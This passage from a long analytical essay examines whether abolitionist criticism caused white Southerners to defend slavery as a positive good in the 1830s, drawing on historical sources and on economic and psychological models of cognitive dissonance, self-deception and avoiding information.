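The churches' records support him. In 1797 the Presbyterian General Assembly voted that slavery was a moral evil, but then that not every slaveholder was guilty of it. The Methodists barred members from holding slaves in 1784, soon delayed the rule, and by 1808 were letting local bodies make their own. David Rice, a leading antislavery minister in Kentucky, urged his state's constitutional convention in 1792 to end slavery because it sapped virtue, yet he didn't free his own slaves even in his will. Evangelical ministers had thus found a way to condemn slavery while excusing the slaveholders in their own congregations, a generation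 before Garrison published anything.

The date in the textbook account is also a problem. Daly notes that neither Nat Turner nor Thomas Dew knew of Garrison's work. Dew's essay was a reply to moral criticism, but the critics were other white Virginians in the state legislature.

Proslavery publishing surged only in 1835, when abolitionists tried to send masses of pamphlets through the Southern mails. This timing supports the view that criticism caused the change, because the surge came when criticism arrived in bulk, not when Garrison started his small newspaper in Boston.

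Daly nevertheless thinks that the South would have had an ideological revolution at about this time even without abolitionists. Nobody can test that directly, and some of his own evidence counts against it. He writes that defenses of slavery were usually responses to criticism. Slaveholders were normally silent, he says, because they rarely felt guilty and, where slavery was profitable, rarely had to justify it. Without critics, a South just as committed to slavery might have written much less about it, as Mannheim would have expected.

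### Cotton, revivals, revolts and votes

The American Yawp's *The Cotton Revolution* identifies seven bales imported by a Liverpool firm in 1785 as the first American cotton to reach Europe. Who Built America?'s *The Consolidation of Slavery in the South, 1790–1836* puts the planters' output at about two million pounds by 1791. They were growing long-staple cotton, which grew only in coastal soils. Short-staple cotton could grow inland, but picking out its sticky seeds by hand took too long. Even a primitive, hand-cranked cotton gin let one worker clean ten times as much. By the early 1800s farmers could grow cotton at a profit almost anywhere south of Virginia, Kentucky and Missouri.

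Planters needed more slaves to grow cotton, but after 1808 federal law banned importing them from Africa. In *Why 1808 Marked a Pivotal Moment in US History*, published by History News Network, the historian Lacy Ford quotes Justice William Johnson of the US Supreme Court, who told a Charleston audience in 1815 that slaveholders should see "in the propagation of their slaves the only resource for future wealth". The price of slaves rose with the demand for them. By 1832 Dew could object that buying and deporting Virginia's slaves would cost about $100 million, a figure Daly reports.

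Slaveholders therefore had a growing stake to defend whether or not anyone criticized them. Charles Sumner, an antislavery senator from Massachusetts, gave this explanation in an 1852 speech collected in *American Eloquence, Volume II*. He said that the nation's turn toward slavery had begun in "the desire for wealth" and that the desire for political power had made it worse. Sumner's opposition to slavery gave him a reason to blame greed, but the dates fit his explanation well.

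The defense of slavery didn't follow the cotton market from year to year, though. Cotton prices collapsed at the end of the 1830s and stayed low for several years, and slave prices fell with them, but Southerners went on defending slavery just as firmly. Stringfellow published his best-selling tract in 1841, and the Methodists and Baptists split over slavery in 1844 and 1845. Rising profits can't explain this persistence, although a planter in debt may defend his remaining property harder.

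Profit also gives people a reason to keep slaves, but not to be proud of it. Daly attributes this pride to religion. Evangelical ministers taught that God rewards upright people in this world, so an evil practice ought to fail. But slavery had become more profitable since the Revolution, and the churches had grown along with it since the Great Revival of 1801, so ministers concluded that God approved of it. Stringfellow examined figures on the South's prosperity and heard in them "God's Providential voice".

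This explains the moral confidence of the 1830s better than profit alone does. It can't explain why Southerners used that confidence to defend slavery, because Northerners went through similar revivals and economic growth, as Daly points out, and some of them became abolitionists. By then most Northerners owned no slaves, so they had no slaveholding of their own to see as approved by God.

Fear of revolt is also a plausible cause of the Southern change. Gabrial (2017), in *The Press and Slavery in America*, found that arguments about slavery in American newspapers broke out around revolts and conspiracies, beginning with Haiti in 1791 and Gabriel Prosser's plot in 1800. *Denmark Vesey and Origins of Radicalism* (elektratig, 2009), a reader's blog post on Ford's work, reports his argument that the Vesey scare of 1822 realigned politics in Charleston and the surrounding Lowcountry. The scare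 came nine years before *The Liberator* first appeared. Votes in the state legislature at the end of 1822 show that it affected the Upcountry less.

But fear could lead slaveholders either to defend slavery or to consider ending it. The Vesey scare in South Carolina prompted Furman's defense of slavery, while Turner's revolt led Virginia's legislators to spend two weeks discussing how to get rid of it. Fear made slavery an urgent subject in both states, but white people's views on what to do about it depended on other things, including how much they stood to lose.

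Slaveholders also stood to lose political power. The Constitution counted three-fifths of the slaves in distributing House seats, and Sumner said in 1852 that this sent 21 members to the House. Loveland and Crowther (2023) add that proslavery rhetoric served to unify Southern opinion, which made it useful to politicians at home even if no Northerner read it.

### Webster's charge and Phillips's answer

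The charge that abolitionists had made things worse dates from the dispute itself. On March 7, 1850, Senator Daniel Webster of Massachusetts, who wanted a compromise between North and South, told the Senate that the abolition societies had produced nothing good in twenty years. He said that thousands of their members were honest people, but he cited Virginia as an example of their effect. He recalled that in 1832 its legislators had freely discussed a plan for gradual abolition, called slavery ugly names and published the debates. After the societies began work in 1835, according to Webster, "the bonds of the slaves were bound more firmly than before", and public opinion in Virginia "shut itself up in its castle". He asked whether anybody there could still talk as Jefferson's grandson had in 1832.

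Webster's dates are weaker evidence than they seem. Virginia's House had already declined to act on abolition in January 1832, and a month later it advanced harsher restrictions on slaves and free Black people, three years before the pamphlets came. Webster was right that Virginians had given up open debate, but that change in what people could safely say doesn't show how many had changed their minds. He also had a motive for blaming abolitionists, since he wanted Northerners to stop agitating and to return fugitive slaves. Even so, in *The Constitution and the Union* he also named the cotton boom and the expansion into new territory as sources of the conflict.

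Wendell Phillips, a Boston abolitionist, defended the movement's methods three years later in a speech that *American Eloquence, Volume II* also prints. He thought that far more Americans were indifferent to slavery than were unsure whether it was wrong, so abolitionists had to use rebuke, sarcasm and ridicule as well as argument. He insisted that they judged people only by acts those people were proud of, and that they had argued every point carefully. The hatred they met "flows necessarily and unavoidably from our position", he said.

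Phillips compared the abolitionists with newer antislavery politicians, such as those in the Free Soil party, which opposed the spread of slavery into the territories. He argued that these politicians had been moderate and polite and had constantly tried to keep their distance from the abolitionists, yet people hated them too as soon as they became effective. If he was right, the tone of the criticism mattered much less than its content.

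The Free Soilers are an imperfect test, because slaveholders may have seen them as more polite abolitionists. Colonel Bland's case is better evidence, because Virginia's legislators denounced his mild proposal before the Revolution, long before there was an abolitionist movement to confuse him with. Neither case shows that Webster was wrong to say abolitionists had tightened the slaves' bonds. Phillips's argument didn't depend on Webster being wrong, since a movement that aims at public opinion across the country can succeed even while slaveholders grow stricter.

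### Whether the South was moving toward emancipation

Webster's charge would be most serious if the South had been on its way to freeing its slaves when the pamphlets arrived. In 1790 that seemed plausible. Northern states were ending slavery, Southern planters were growing less tobacco and so profiting less from their slaves, and some of the Southern founders were freeing theirs, as Daly describes. According to the publisher's summary of Tise's book, most slaveowners still agreed in the 1830s that slavery was an evil to remove as soon as possible. But that doesn't show that emancipation was near, because people can hold this view for a very long time, as Jefferson did for most of his life.

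Lacy Ford's *Deliver Us from Evil* (2009) gives a more useful answer because it treats the South as two regions. The upper South, which included Virginia, had grown tobacco and had more slaves than its declining farms could use. The lower South grew cotton and wanted more slaves. Jacksonian America's *Review of Lacy K. Ford, Deliver Us from Evil* (2010) reports Ford's view that the upper South paid only lip service to ending slavery, even in the hopeful years before 1808. The cotton boom led whites in the lower South to lose all interest in emancipation, however gradual or fully compensated, according to the publisher's description of the book in Schweitzer Online's *Deliver Us from Evil*. After that, the lower South had no path to emancipation that abolitionists could have blocked.

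Whites in the upper South did want fewer slaves there. They talked of gradual emancipation and colonization, but selling people to the cotton states was easier. In his History News Network essay, Ford describes this as a plan to "whiten" the region while bringing money into it. If Virginia had carried out the plan, it would have had less slavery, but the people sold would still have been enslaved, picking cotton in Mississippi. Ford adds that the trade tied upper South whites more closely to the idea that one can own a person. The trade was also unreliable, because lower South legislatures banned or restricted the import of slaves for sale whenever they feared unrest.

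Lower South whites meant to keep their slaves, so they needed a better justification. A small group of ministers and lay leaders had begun to offer one in the early 1800s. They preached paternalism, the doctrine that a master owes his slaves physical care and Christian teaching and that slavery is decent if he provides them. Ford thinks the end of the African trade made this plausible, because fewer slaves were now strangers from abroad. The doctrine spread slowly and became dominant by the late 1830s, though masters mostly ignored it in practice.

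Paternalism is probably the best evidence against the textbook account, since it was spreading for decades before the mail campaign, though abolitionist pressure could still have sped up its spread at the end. The historian Eugene Genovese had earlier explained paternalism as a rejection of capitalism. *I Own My Slaves, but They Also Own Me* finds that implausible, because slaveholders mass-produced crops for a world market and bought and sold people in another market.

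Abolitionists criticized both the upper and lower South in the 1830s. Upper South whites went on selling slaves southward and rewrote their state constitutions to reduce the influence of free Black people. In the lower South, religious leaders argued that Black people were suited to slavery by race, that slavery kept white people united, and that paternalism kept order. The lower South, which had the larger stake in slavery, thus produced the fuller defense of it. The regions also differed in other ways, including the share of people enslaved, so the comparison can't show that the larger stake caused the difference. It does suggest that criticism alone didn't determine how white Southerners responded.

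Virginia is the doubtful case. The main vote in 1832 was close, and another legislature might have tried again if the question had stayed open, but nobody did after 1835. Abolitionists may have helped prevent a second attempt, but given what Virginians had been proposing, a successful one would probably have sent most of the slaves out of the state and freed only some of them.

### Searching old newspapers by computer

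Millions of digitized pages should help show when people's language changed. In *A Data-driven Investigation of Euphemistic Language*, Park and Cordell (2025) collected passages containing "slave" or "servant" from seven newspapers printed between 1850 and 1865, three antislavery and four Southern. They used a program that places words from similar contexts close together, then checked which region used the neighboring words more.

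In both regions, "slave" appeared near the same kinds of words, mostly about law, government and the economy, such as "congress" and "constitution". But "servant" appeared near "cook", "apron" and "linen" in the Southern papers, and near "god", "christ" and "bible" in the antislavery papers. Park and Cordell conclude that Southern editors used "servant" to make slavery sound like a warm household.

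That may be so, but some of the words have more ordinary explanations. "Flannel" and "cottonade", which turned up in the Nashville paper, could come from shop advertisements for servants' clothes, although the researchers removed those that ran repeatedly. The religious words in the Northern papers may come from phrases like "servant of Christ", which need not refer to slavery. Because the papers begin in 1850, the study can compare regions but can't show that either had changed since the 1820s.

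*Text-based inference of moral sentiment change* (Xie, Ferreira Pinto and colleagues, 2020) covers the right years. The researchers measured, decade by decade, whether "slavery" stood closer to words for virtue or words for vice in a huge collection of English-language books from 1800 to 1999. The word's score began near the border between the two and moved steadily toward vice, with a drop around the 1860s. The method correctly sorted 90 percent of its test words into good and bad, but that test used the English of the 1990s. Its main weakness for this question is that it combines all the books. If Southern writers grew prouder of slavery while a larger number of Northern and British writers condemned it, the average score would still fall.

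A better study would follow Southern newspapers month by month from the 1820s to 1840 and compare towns that received the abolitionist pamphlets in 1835 with similar towns that did not. It would have to separate the editors' own words from reprinted articles and advertisements. Even then, it would measure only what editors chose to print, and by the late 1830s a Southern editor with doubts about slavery had good reason not to publish them.

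### What the abolitionists changed

The narrowest claim that fits this evidence is that abolitionists, by sending large numbers of pamphlets south, caused white Southerners to publish more defenses of slavery after 1835, to publish them sooner than they otherwise would have, and to write them as answers to the charge of sin. The timing of the surge, the West Indian precedent and the choice of Bible passages all support this. Nobody has measured how much of the surge the pamphlets caused. White Southerners in the cotton states had decided to keep slavery well before the pamphlets came, for reasons that had much more to do with cotton than with abolitionist criticism.

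## Why people who profit may change their beliefs instead of their conduct

A planter who suspected that the abolitionists were right could free his slaves, or keep them and live with a bad conscience. He could also come to believe that he was doing nothing wrong, and keep them without guilt. Psychologists and economists have tried to work out when people change their beliefs in this way.

### Cognitive dissonance

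In 1957 the American psychologist Leon Festinger proposed that people feel discomfort, which he called cognitive dissonance, when two of their thoughts conflict or when they notice that they are acting against what they believe. Somewhat like hunger, this discomfort can be mild or strong, pushes people to relieve it, and fades once they do. But the theory does not require them to relieve it by doing good. A man who thinks his conduct is wrong can ease the discomfort by changing his conduct or by deciding that it isn't wrong.

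A person who profits can also avoid noticing that his conduct conflicts with his beliefs. The textbook chapter *Cognitive Dissonance*, by Buttlar, Solovjeva and colleagues, introduces the theory with a man named Paul, who makes passionate dinner speeches against cruelty to animals while eating a steak.

Festinger and James Carlsmith ran the best-known experiment in 1959. Students did a long, dull task and were then paid either $1 or $20 to tell another student that it had been fun. Afterward, the students who got $1 rated the task as more enjoyable than the others did. Festinger argued that $20 is a good enough reason to tell a small lie but $1 isn't, so the students who got $1 felt more discomfort and relieved it by deciding that the task hadn't been so bad. Later experimenters reported that this happened only when people felt they had chosen freely and their act had a bad result that they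 could have foreseen.

The condition about choice applies to the necessary-evil defense. A slaveholder who thought he had no safe way to free anyone believed he had made no choice, so he could admit that slavery was wrong without much discomfort. Once someone persuaded him that he did have a choice, he would need a different defense.

The $20 result is harder to apply to slaveholders. If a large reward makes self-persuasion unnecessary, the richest planters should have had the least need for proslavery beliefs, since they could tell themselves that they held slaves for the money. Money probably excuses a small lie about a dull task but not a grave wrong, at least for someone who wants to think of himself as decent. This is a guess, because researchers can't ethically test it.

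In 2024, David Vaidis, who co-wrote the textbook chapter, published a replication of the experiments that he had led with 4,898 participants in 39 laboratories across 19 countries. Some participants wrote an essay against their own opinion after being told they were free to refuse, some wrote one without that freedom, and the rest wrote about something neutral. According to the theory, the first group should have changed their minds more than the second, but the two groups did not differ significantly. Both ended up closer to the opinion they had argued for than the people who wrote neutral essays were.

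Arguing for a position does seem to move people toward it, but this may be because they find their own arguments convincing, rather than because they feel bad about having freely argued for it. If so, a minister who wrote a proslavery tract could have convinced himself that slavery was right without first feeling guilty.

### How stronger guilt can lead to more wrongdoing

People who feel bad when they break their own moral standards will usually do less of a profitable wrong than they would out of self-interest alone. But the economist Rabin (1994), in *Cognitive Dissonance and Social Change*, showed that they can end up doing more of it when critics make them feel worse, because they then have more reason to convince themselves that the activity is moral. If each person's beliefs also affect other people's, they may convince one another, and the whole society may end up doing more of it.

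In this kind of model, a person chooses how much of the activity to engage in and how much of it to regard as morally acceptable. Konow (2000), in *Fair Shares*, adopted Rabin's method and spelled out the three terms. The model starts with the person's material gain and subtracts dissonance and a penalty for self-deception. Dissonance grows with the gap between what he does and what he thinks acceptable. The penalty grows with the gap between what he thinks acceptable and what he would think if he had nothing at stake. In Rabin's version, a person with nothing at stake would always think that none of the activity is moral.

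Self-deception is difficult because people can't believe just anything. According to Konow, they have to search for arguments that justify the new belief, and rationalizing is unpleasant. In his model, both penalties grow at an increasing rate as the gaps widen.

Some invented numbers show what this implies. A landowner can demand *y* hours of unpaid labor a month. When he is honest with himself he thinks the right number is zero, but he can bring himself to believe that *b* hours are acceptable. His satisfaction is

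90*y* − *y*²/2 − *g*(*y* − *b*)²/2 − *kb*²/2

where *g* is the strength of his guilt and *k* is the difficulty of fooling himself. If both are 1, he does best by demanding 60 hours and believing that 30 are acceptable. Now critics make his guilt four times as strong. He cuts his demand to 50 hours but raises what he thinks acceptable to 40.

Criticism therefore makes a man on his own behave better, although it also gives him a worse idea of what is right. Konow proved that this holds in general for one person, apart from some extreme cases, and notes that the result parallels one of Rabin's. The paradox appears only when the landowner has neighbors. They have heard the same critics, and each has looked for arguments and shared them with the others. Suppose this makes self-deception 60 percent easier, so that *k* falls to 0.4. The landowner then demands 66 hours, more than he did before anyone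 criticized him, and thinks 60 of them acceptable.

A published defense of slavery could have had the same effect on a much larger scale. Stringfellow's catalog of Bible passages saved readers the work of finding them.

Konow also sorts people by whether they can bear to act against their beliefs and whether they can deceive themselves. Someone who can't act against his beliefs but can bend them is "self-deceptive". Someone who can't fool himself but can live with guilt is "selfish", and someone who can do neither is "fair". Coles, who freed his slaves, comes close to the fair type. Jefferson kept calling slavery a reproach while he owned hundreds of people, so on this question he was nearer to the selfish type, although his remarks about Black people's abilities suggest that he bent his beliefs somewhat too. Later defenders are harder to sort. Calling Calhoun self-deceptive, for example,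 assumes that he would have thought slavery wrong if he had owned no slaves, which nobody can observe.

### A worked example of hardening and reform

The next example also uses invented numbers, and it isn't Rabin's. It follows a whole group instead of one landowner, and each member either takes part in a practice or stays out.

Half the members gain 100 from taking part in the practice and half gain 50. Anyone who takes part while thinking it wrong feels guilt, which lowers his payoff by 60. He can get rid of the guilt by coming to believe that the practice is right, but this lowers his payoff by 80(1 − *s*), where *s* is the share of the group who already believe it. The reduction is 80 if nobody believes it and 40 if half do. Anyone who stays out has a payoff of zero.

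| Situation | Gains 100, guilty | Gains 100, believing | Gains 50, guilty | Gains 50, believing |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Guilt 60, belief costs 80 | 40 | 20 | −10 | −30 |
| Guilt 90, belief costs 80 | 10 | 20 | −40 | −30 |
| Guilt 90, belief costs 40 | 10 | 60 | −40 | 10 |
| Guilt 120, belief costs 150 | −20 | −50 | −70 | −100 |

At first, guilt lowers the payoff from taking part by 60, and nobody believes the practice is right. The high gainers take part with a bad conscience, because 40 is better than either 20 or nothing. The low gainers would lose by taking part, so they stay out.

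Critics then raise the penalty from guilt to 90. The high gainers now do better by believing, so all of them adopt the belief. With half the group believing, the penalty for holding the belief falls to 40. A low gainer can now come out 10 ahead by adopting the belief and taking part, so the low gainers do the same. The criticism has doubled the number of people taking part in the condemned conduct, and none of them feels guilty.

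The same critics might have succeeded by stopping earlier. If guilt had started at 40, both halves of the group would have taken part uneasily, and raising it to 60 would have driven out the half that gained less. Raising it further to 90 leads that half to rejoin, now believing that taking part is right.

Falling silent afterward doesn't help the critics either. Once everyone holds the belief, holding it is no burden, and it protects people from guilt of any size. The critics could let guilt fall back to 60, or raise it to 1,000, without changing anyone's conduct. The belief could have taken hold even at a guilt of 60 if something else had first persuaded more than a quarter of the group, because it would then have burdened the high gainers less than their guilt did.

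Reform requires both stronger guilt and a belief that is harder to adopt. Suppose guilt reduces a participant's payoff by 120, belief reduces it by 150(1 − *s*), and nobody believes yet. High gainers, who gain 100 from taking part, would end up with a net loss of 20 if they felt guilty and 50 if they talked themselves out of it, so they stop, and so does everybody else. If only guilt had become stronger, belief would still have reduced the payoff by 80, and high gainers would have adopted it for a net gain of 20. If only belief had become harder to adopt, guilt would have stayed at 90, and they would have continued with a bad conscience for a net gain of 10.

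In this example, the practice ends only if the burden of guilt and the difficulty of self-deception each outweigh the most any member can gain from it. Critics can make guilt more painful through rebuke, and they can make self-deception harder by using evidence and argument to weaken the excuses. Wendell Phillips thought indifference called for rebuke as well as argument. The example gives a reason to worry that rebuke without enough argument will lead people to deceive themselves instead of changing their conduct, at least when they have a lot to lose.

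It also shows why a larger stake matters. If cotton prices rise and the high gainers now gain 130, guilt of 120 no longer stops them, even if deceiving themselves would still take more effort than it is worth.

The weakest assumption is that every believer makes it easier for others to believe. A careful person would discount the moral judgment of a neighbor who profits from the practice. A minister who owned no slaves might persuade more people than ten planters could. The formula for *s* gives every believer the same weight, and nobody has measured how much one more believer changes how easy it is to believe.

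### Profit without critics

A person can also persuade himself that a practice nobody has criticized is acceptable, simply because he has started doing more of it. Östling (2009), in *Economic Influences on Moral Values*, added Rabin's and Konow's approach to the standard economic model of a shopper with a fixed budget. The shopper thinks some goods are immoral to buy. The more of such a good she buys, the more discomfort she feels, and the more she benefits from thinking the good less immoral.

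In a simplified version of Östling's formula, a buyer's discomfort is the wrongness she sees in a good multiplied by the amount she buys. If her honest rating of the wrongness is 10, she might lower it to 8 when she buys four units and to 4 when she buys twelve. Anything that leads her to buy more will therefore soften her morals, including a higher income or a lower price for something used with the immoral good. Östling mentions that the Catholic Church lifted its ban on eating meat on Fridays in the mid-1960s, supposedly because people had grown richer and meat had become cheaper. He also compared income with moral attitudes in the World Values Survey, which polls people in many countries. The results fit his prediction about income, but he calls the analysis preliminary and not entirely conclusive.

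The cotton gin complemented slave labor in this sense, so by Östling's reasoning the gin alone would have made slavery look less wrong to planters, even before Garrison began publishing. Paternalism did spread among whites in the lower South in those decades, which fits this reasoning. But this makes it harder to attribute what happened after 1835 to the kind of guilt Rabin describes, because profit and criticism push beliefs in the same direction.

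Cruelty may have a similar effect. *Explaining Preferences from Behavior*, by Acharya, Blackwell and Sen, uses dissonance theory to model how hostility toward an ethnic or racial group can grow after people have committed violence against it. In the model, people come to hate those they have attacked because it is uncomfortable to have hurt someone who didn't deserve it. This reverses the usual account, in which hatred leads to violence. The model shows only that this is a consistent possibility. On a plantation, it would be very hard to tell whether the hostility came before or after the violence, because punishment went on year after year.

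### Racism and the value of property

In *Reconstructing Racism*, Grynaviski and Munger (2017) apply similar ideas to the South. They argue that Southern whites devised racism consciously, "though perhaps not intentionally", and that it came to serve two purposes. One was to legitimize owning slaves and treating them savagely, which protected the value of slaveholders' property. The other was to let slaveholders explain, to themselves and to outsiders, how a good person could own slaves.

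The first purpose depended on what other people believed. A buyer who expected emancipation in ten years would pay for at most ten years of labor, and nothing for the labor of children not yet grown. Every slaveholder therefore had a financial interest in others believing that slavery was right and would last, but his own belief hardly affected the price. To protect their property, planters would want proslavery ideas to spread, but a planter might want to believe them himself for the sake of his conscience.

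Grynaviski and Munger say the two purposes conflicted, and they describe two pictures of Black people that slaveholders used. In one, slaves were less than fully human and needed an owner's care as children need a father's. In the other, they were a different kind of being, like cattle or horses, and their owner owed them only upkeep. The first picture let owners think well of themselves but gave them duties, and it implied that slaves, like children, could outgrow the need for care. The second freed owners of nearly all duties but made it odd to preach to slaves or try them for crimes, as Southerners did.

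It is also hard to see how people could consciously devise a belief and then take comfort in it, since someone who knows he has made up an excuse gets little comfort from it. Grynaviski and Munger joke about this in a footnote on the television comedy *Seinfeld*, where George's advice for beating a lie detector is to believe the lie. A whole society can come to believe its own excuse more easily than one person can, because even if the people who first devised it knew it was an excuse, their grandchildren learned it as a fact.

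They date the change much as the textbooks do, suggesting that the turning point might be Virginia's failure to abolish slavery in 1832. In their account, Southern politicians who opposed slavery had largely disappeared within five years. But the racial ideas were older, as Jefferson's "suspicion" shows. If slaveholders devised racism, they did so well before the abolitionists arrived, and the change in the 1830s was that they relied on it more.

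Grynaviski and Munger's argument is best where it deals with the persistence of racism after slavery ended in 1865. They take this as evidence against assuming that societies gradually correct their moral intuitions. One reason, shown in the worked example, is that when everyone in a group holds a belief, no member loses anything by keeping it, even after the gain that first made it attractive has gone. Another reason is that some of the gain remained. White landowners after the war still wanted cheap labor, and white politicians still wanted to keep Black men from voting.

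### Whether slaveholders felt guilty

In Rabin's model, criticism works by making people feel worse about themselves, so the model can explain Southern hardening only if slaveholders could feel guilty about slavery. The historian Charles Sellers argued in 1960 that they could. White Southerners had grown up with the Declaration of Independence and evangelical Christianity, and in his view they never fully believed their own defense of slavery. He took its shrillness as a sign of inner conflict. Gaines Foster, another historian, reviewed the evidence for such guilt in 1990 and found it weak.

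Foster had the better case, because Sellers's sort of argument takes a loud defense as evidence of guilt and then uses the guilt to explain the loud defense. People also defend themselves loudly when they fear losing their property or want votes. Private papers are more direct evidence, and Faust found few signs of guilt in them.

This doesn't refute the model, though, because successful self-persuasion removes the guilt. A planter with an easy conscience in 1850 may never have had doubts, or he may have got rid of them in 1836. In the worked example, nobody feels guilty at the end, and people born into the group later can adopt the belief without feeling guilty first, so the model needs guilt only among the people who change first.

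A fair test of the model would follow the same people over time, using letters from before and after the criticism reached them. Jefferson, the slaveholder whose guilt is best documented, felt the reproach for decades but never came to call slavery good. Coles felt it and freed his slaves. Neither man fits the model. Better support would be letters from a slaveholder who was uneasy in the 1820s and confident by 1840. Richard Furman's assurance in 1823 that a just master could "rest satisfied" suggests that he knew of some who were uneasy, but this is weak evidence because he was also writing to reassure a governor.

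Some planters probably reasoned their way out of guilt, but there is too little evidence of guilt to conclude that it was the main cause of the change across the South.

### Experiments on convenient beliefs

Laboratory experiments can at least test whether having a stake in the outcome changes what people sincerely think is right. Konow recruited 360 students at Loyola Marymount University in Los Angeles and had most of them work in pairs, stuffing fundraising letters into envelopes. One member of each pair, chosen arbitrarily, then divided the pair's earnings.

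In the most revealing version, everyone prepared ten letters. The divider earned a credit of 55 to 75 cents for each letter, and his partner earned only 25 to 45 cents. The instructions said that the difference was arbitrary and unrelated to anyone's work, but it gave the divider a flimsy excuse for taking more than half. He was then unexpectedly asked to divide the earnings of two strangers, one with his own high rate and one with his partner's low rate. His own pay no longer depended on the split. If he had taken extra in the first round while knowing that it was unfair, he should now split the money evenly. If he had persuaded himself that a higher rate deserves more, he should favor the stranger with the higher rate. For comparison, other students who had never had a stake also divided strangers' earnings.

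Konow concluded that self-deception accounted for a substantial part of the unfair behavior. The estimate comes from the 36 people in the two-round version, a small group. They had also just written down their reasons for the first division, and some may have kept to those reasons in the second round to look consistent. Konow thinks the method is more likely to understate self-deception than to overstate it.

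Linda Babcock, George Loewenstein and their colleagues found something similar in a mock lawsuit. Pairs of participants, one playing the plaintiff and the other the defendant, read the same papers from a real Texas case in which an injured motorcyclist had sued a driver for $100,000. They tried to settle while delay cost them both money. Before bargaining, each privately guessed what a judge would award, with a bonus for accuracy. The plaintiffs' guesses averaged about $14,500 higher than the defendants'.

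The researchers then varied when participants learned which side they were on. When participants learned it before reading the case, 28 percent of pairs failed to settle, compared with 6 percent when they learned it afterward. Knowing their side beforehand evidently affects how people read. A planter's son likewise knew his side before he first read the passage on bondmen in Leviticus.

People can also excuse themselves by thinking badly of the other party. Economists tested this with a "corruption game" in which two players earned the same number of tokens. One could take some of the other's tokens, while the other could accept a side payment that left the pair with less money overall. Some takers could take more than others, but their partners didn't know this and so had no reason to behave differently. Takers who could take more did so, and they were also more likely to believe that their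 partners would accept the side payment, which made it easier to justify taking from them.

These experiments all involve small sums and last about an hour, whereas eating meat is a lifelong habit. Many people who eat meat dislike the thought of animals suffering, a conflict psychologists call the meat paradox. *Resolving the meat-paradox* (Bastian and Loughnan, 2017) puts the share of Americans who eat meat at about 97 percent and argues that meat eaters stay comfortable by playing down the harm, denying responsibility for it, and keeping it separate from their picture of themselves.

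Harm matters only if the victim can feel it, so people can play down harm to animals by doubting that animals have much of a mind. In a 2010 experiment, Steve Loughnan, Nick Haslam and Brock Bastian gave participants either dried beef or nuts, then asked them about a cow. Those who ate beef gave the cow a lower moral standing. In later studies, the same researchers and a colleague found that meat eaters rated food animals' minds lower after a reminder that meat involves suffering. That reminder is the closest these experiments come to moral criticism.

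Another result suggests that people may not need to feel guilty to form such beliefs. Boyka Bratanova, Loughnan and Bastian told people about an unfamiliar animal in a distant country. When it was described as food, people thought it less able to suffer, whether or not humans had killed it. The participants hadn't eaten the animal and had no reason to feel guilty, so classifying it as food seems to have been enough to change their view. Children in slave societies likewise learned who was a slave long before they could have wronged one.

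People can more easily deny responsibility for an act that seems unavoidable. Bastian and Loughnan report a study in which Jared Piazza and colleagues asked around 300 people for three reasons why eating meat is all right. In two samples, 17 to 23 percent of the reasons were that eating meat is natural, and 10 to 12 percent were that it is normal. People who agreed more strongly that eating meat is natural also reported eating more meat, though the belief could be the cause or the result.

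The two Southern defenses of slavery match the first two ways of staying comfortable. Those who called slavery a necessary evil admitted the harm but denied responsibility for it. Those who called it a positive good denied the harm, and could then accept responsibility with pride. Bastian and Loughnan point out that restaurants decorate their menus with smiling animals, as if the animals were glad to take part. Dew's picture of merry slaves who loved their masters served the same purpose for his readers. But enslaved people, unlike animals, could contradict the picture. They ran away, rebelled and in some cases wrote books, which should have made denial harder for slaveholders than it is for diners.

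Moral criticism may also be unusually likely to provoke denial. In *Changing Ethically Troublesome Behavior*, Bastian compares ethical campaigns with health campaigns. People who hear that meat is cruel learn that they may be less good than they thought. They resist this much harder than learning that meat is bad for the heart and that they may be less healthy than they thought. Bastian warns that a badly designed ethical campaign can leave people more committed to what they were doing.

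The experiments on meat only partly support that warning. They show that people think less of animals after a reminder of suffering, but not that they then eat more meat. Konow's result for a single person predicts slightly better conduct along with worse beliefs, and the experiments don't rule that out. The full paradox, in which criticism increases the criticized conduct, requires people to persuade one another over months or years. None of these experiments lasted long enough or brought enough people together to observe it.

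### Preferring not to know

A person who wants to go on profiting may not need a false belief if he can avoid finding out the truth. In *Moral Preferences, Moral Constraints, and Self-Serving Biases*, Rabin (1995) compared two kinds of people. The first cares directly about the harm he might do and weighs it against his own enjoyment. The second follows a rule against doing anything too likely to hurt others, and enjoys himself fully as long as the risk stays under his limit. The two can behave identically if their beliefs are fixed, but they respond differently when someone offers them information.

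Suppose two men would each gain 0.5 from an activity that both think has a 40 percent chance of causing harm, and the harm would count as 1. The caring man subtracts 0.4 for the risk, so he expects to come out 0.1 ahead. The rule-follower subtracts nothing, because his rule allows the activity up to a 50 percent chance of harm, so he expects the full 0.5. Both go ahead. Now suppose a free inquiry would settle for certain whether the activity is harmful. Either man would stop if it were, so with the inquiry each has a 60 percent chance of gaining 0.5, which is an expected gain of 0.3. That is more than the caring man expects without the inquiry and less than the rule-follower expects, so the caring man wants it and the rule-follower turns it down. The rule-follower then does harm 40 percent of the time, and his conscience doesn't trouble him.

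If he had thought the chance of harm was 60 percent, he would have welcomed the same inquiry, because the result might have allowed him to act. So one sign of such a person is that he wants an investigation only when the current evidence is against him. Rabin quotes Richard von Weizsäcker, the West German president, who said of Germans under the Nazis that there had been "many ways of not burdening one's conscience".

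This model is more encouraging for critics than the one about guilt. According to Rabin, forcing people to face the facts improves their conduct, but merely making facts available can worsen it, because people pick the ones that suit them. This effect disappears if people hold themselves responsible for how they form their beliefs as well as for what they do. Rabin also suggests getting people to settle their moral principles before they know where their interests lie, which the mock lawsuit supports. He doubts that such biases are strong enough to make morality powerless.

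Calhoun's fight to keep petitions out of the Senate looks like the rule-follower's refusal, although his political reasons alone would have been enough to explain it. The petitions he chose for the Senate to hear also fit, since a listener could come away angry at abolitionists without learning anything about slavery.

A critic worried about the first model would use words like "sin" sparingly, while one who trusted the second would describe a slave auction in as much detail as possible. Abolitionists called slavery a sin and described it in detail, often in the same pamphlet, so the Southern record can't show whether slaveholders were reacting to the accusation or the description.

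## How groups react to criticism from outsiders

The Virginia legislators who called slavery an evil in 1832 were addressing fellow Virginians, but the antislavery pamphlets that reached the South three years later came from Northerners. Psychologists and political scientists have since tested whether people dismiss criticism from outsiders that they would consider from a member of their own group, and whether outside criticism makes people defend the criticized conduct more strongly. They have found much better evidence for the first effect than for the second.

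### The same words from a stranger

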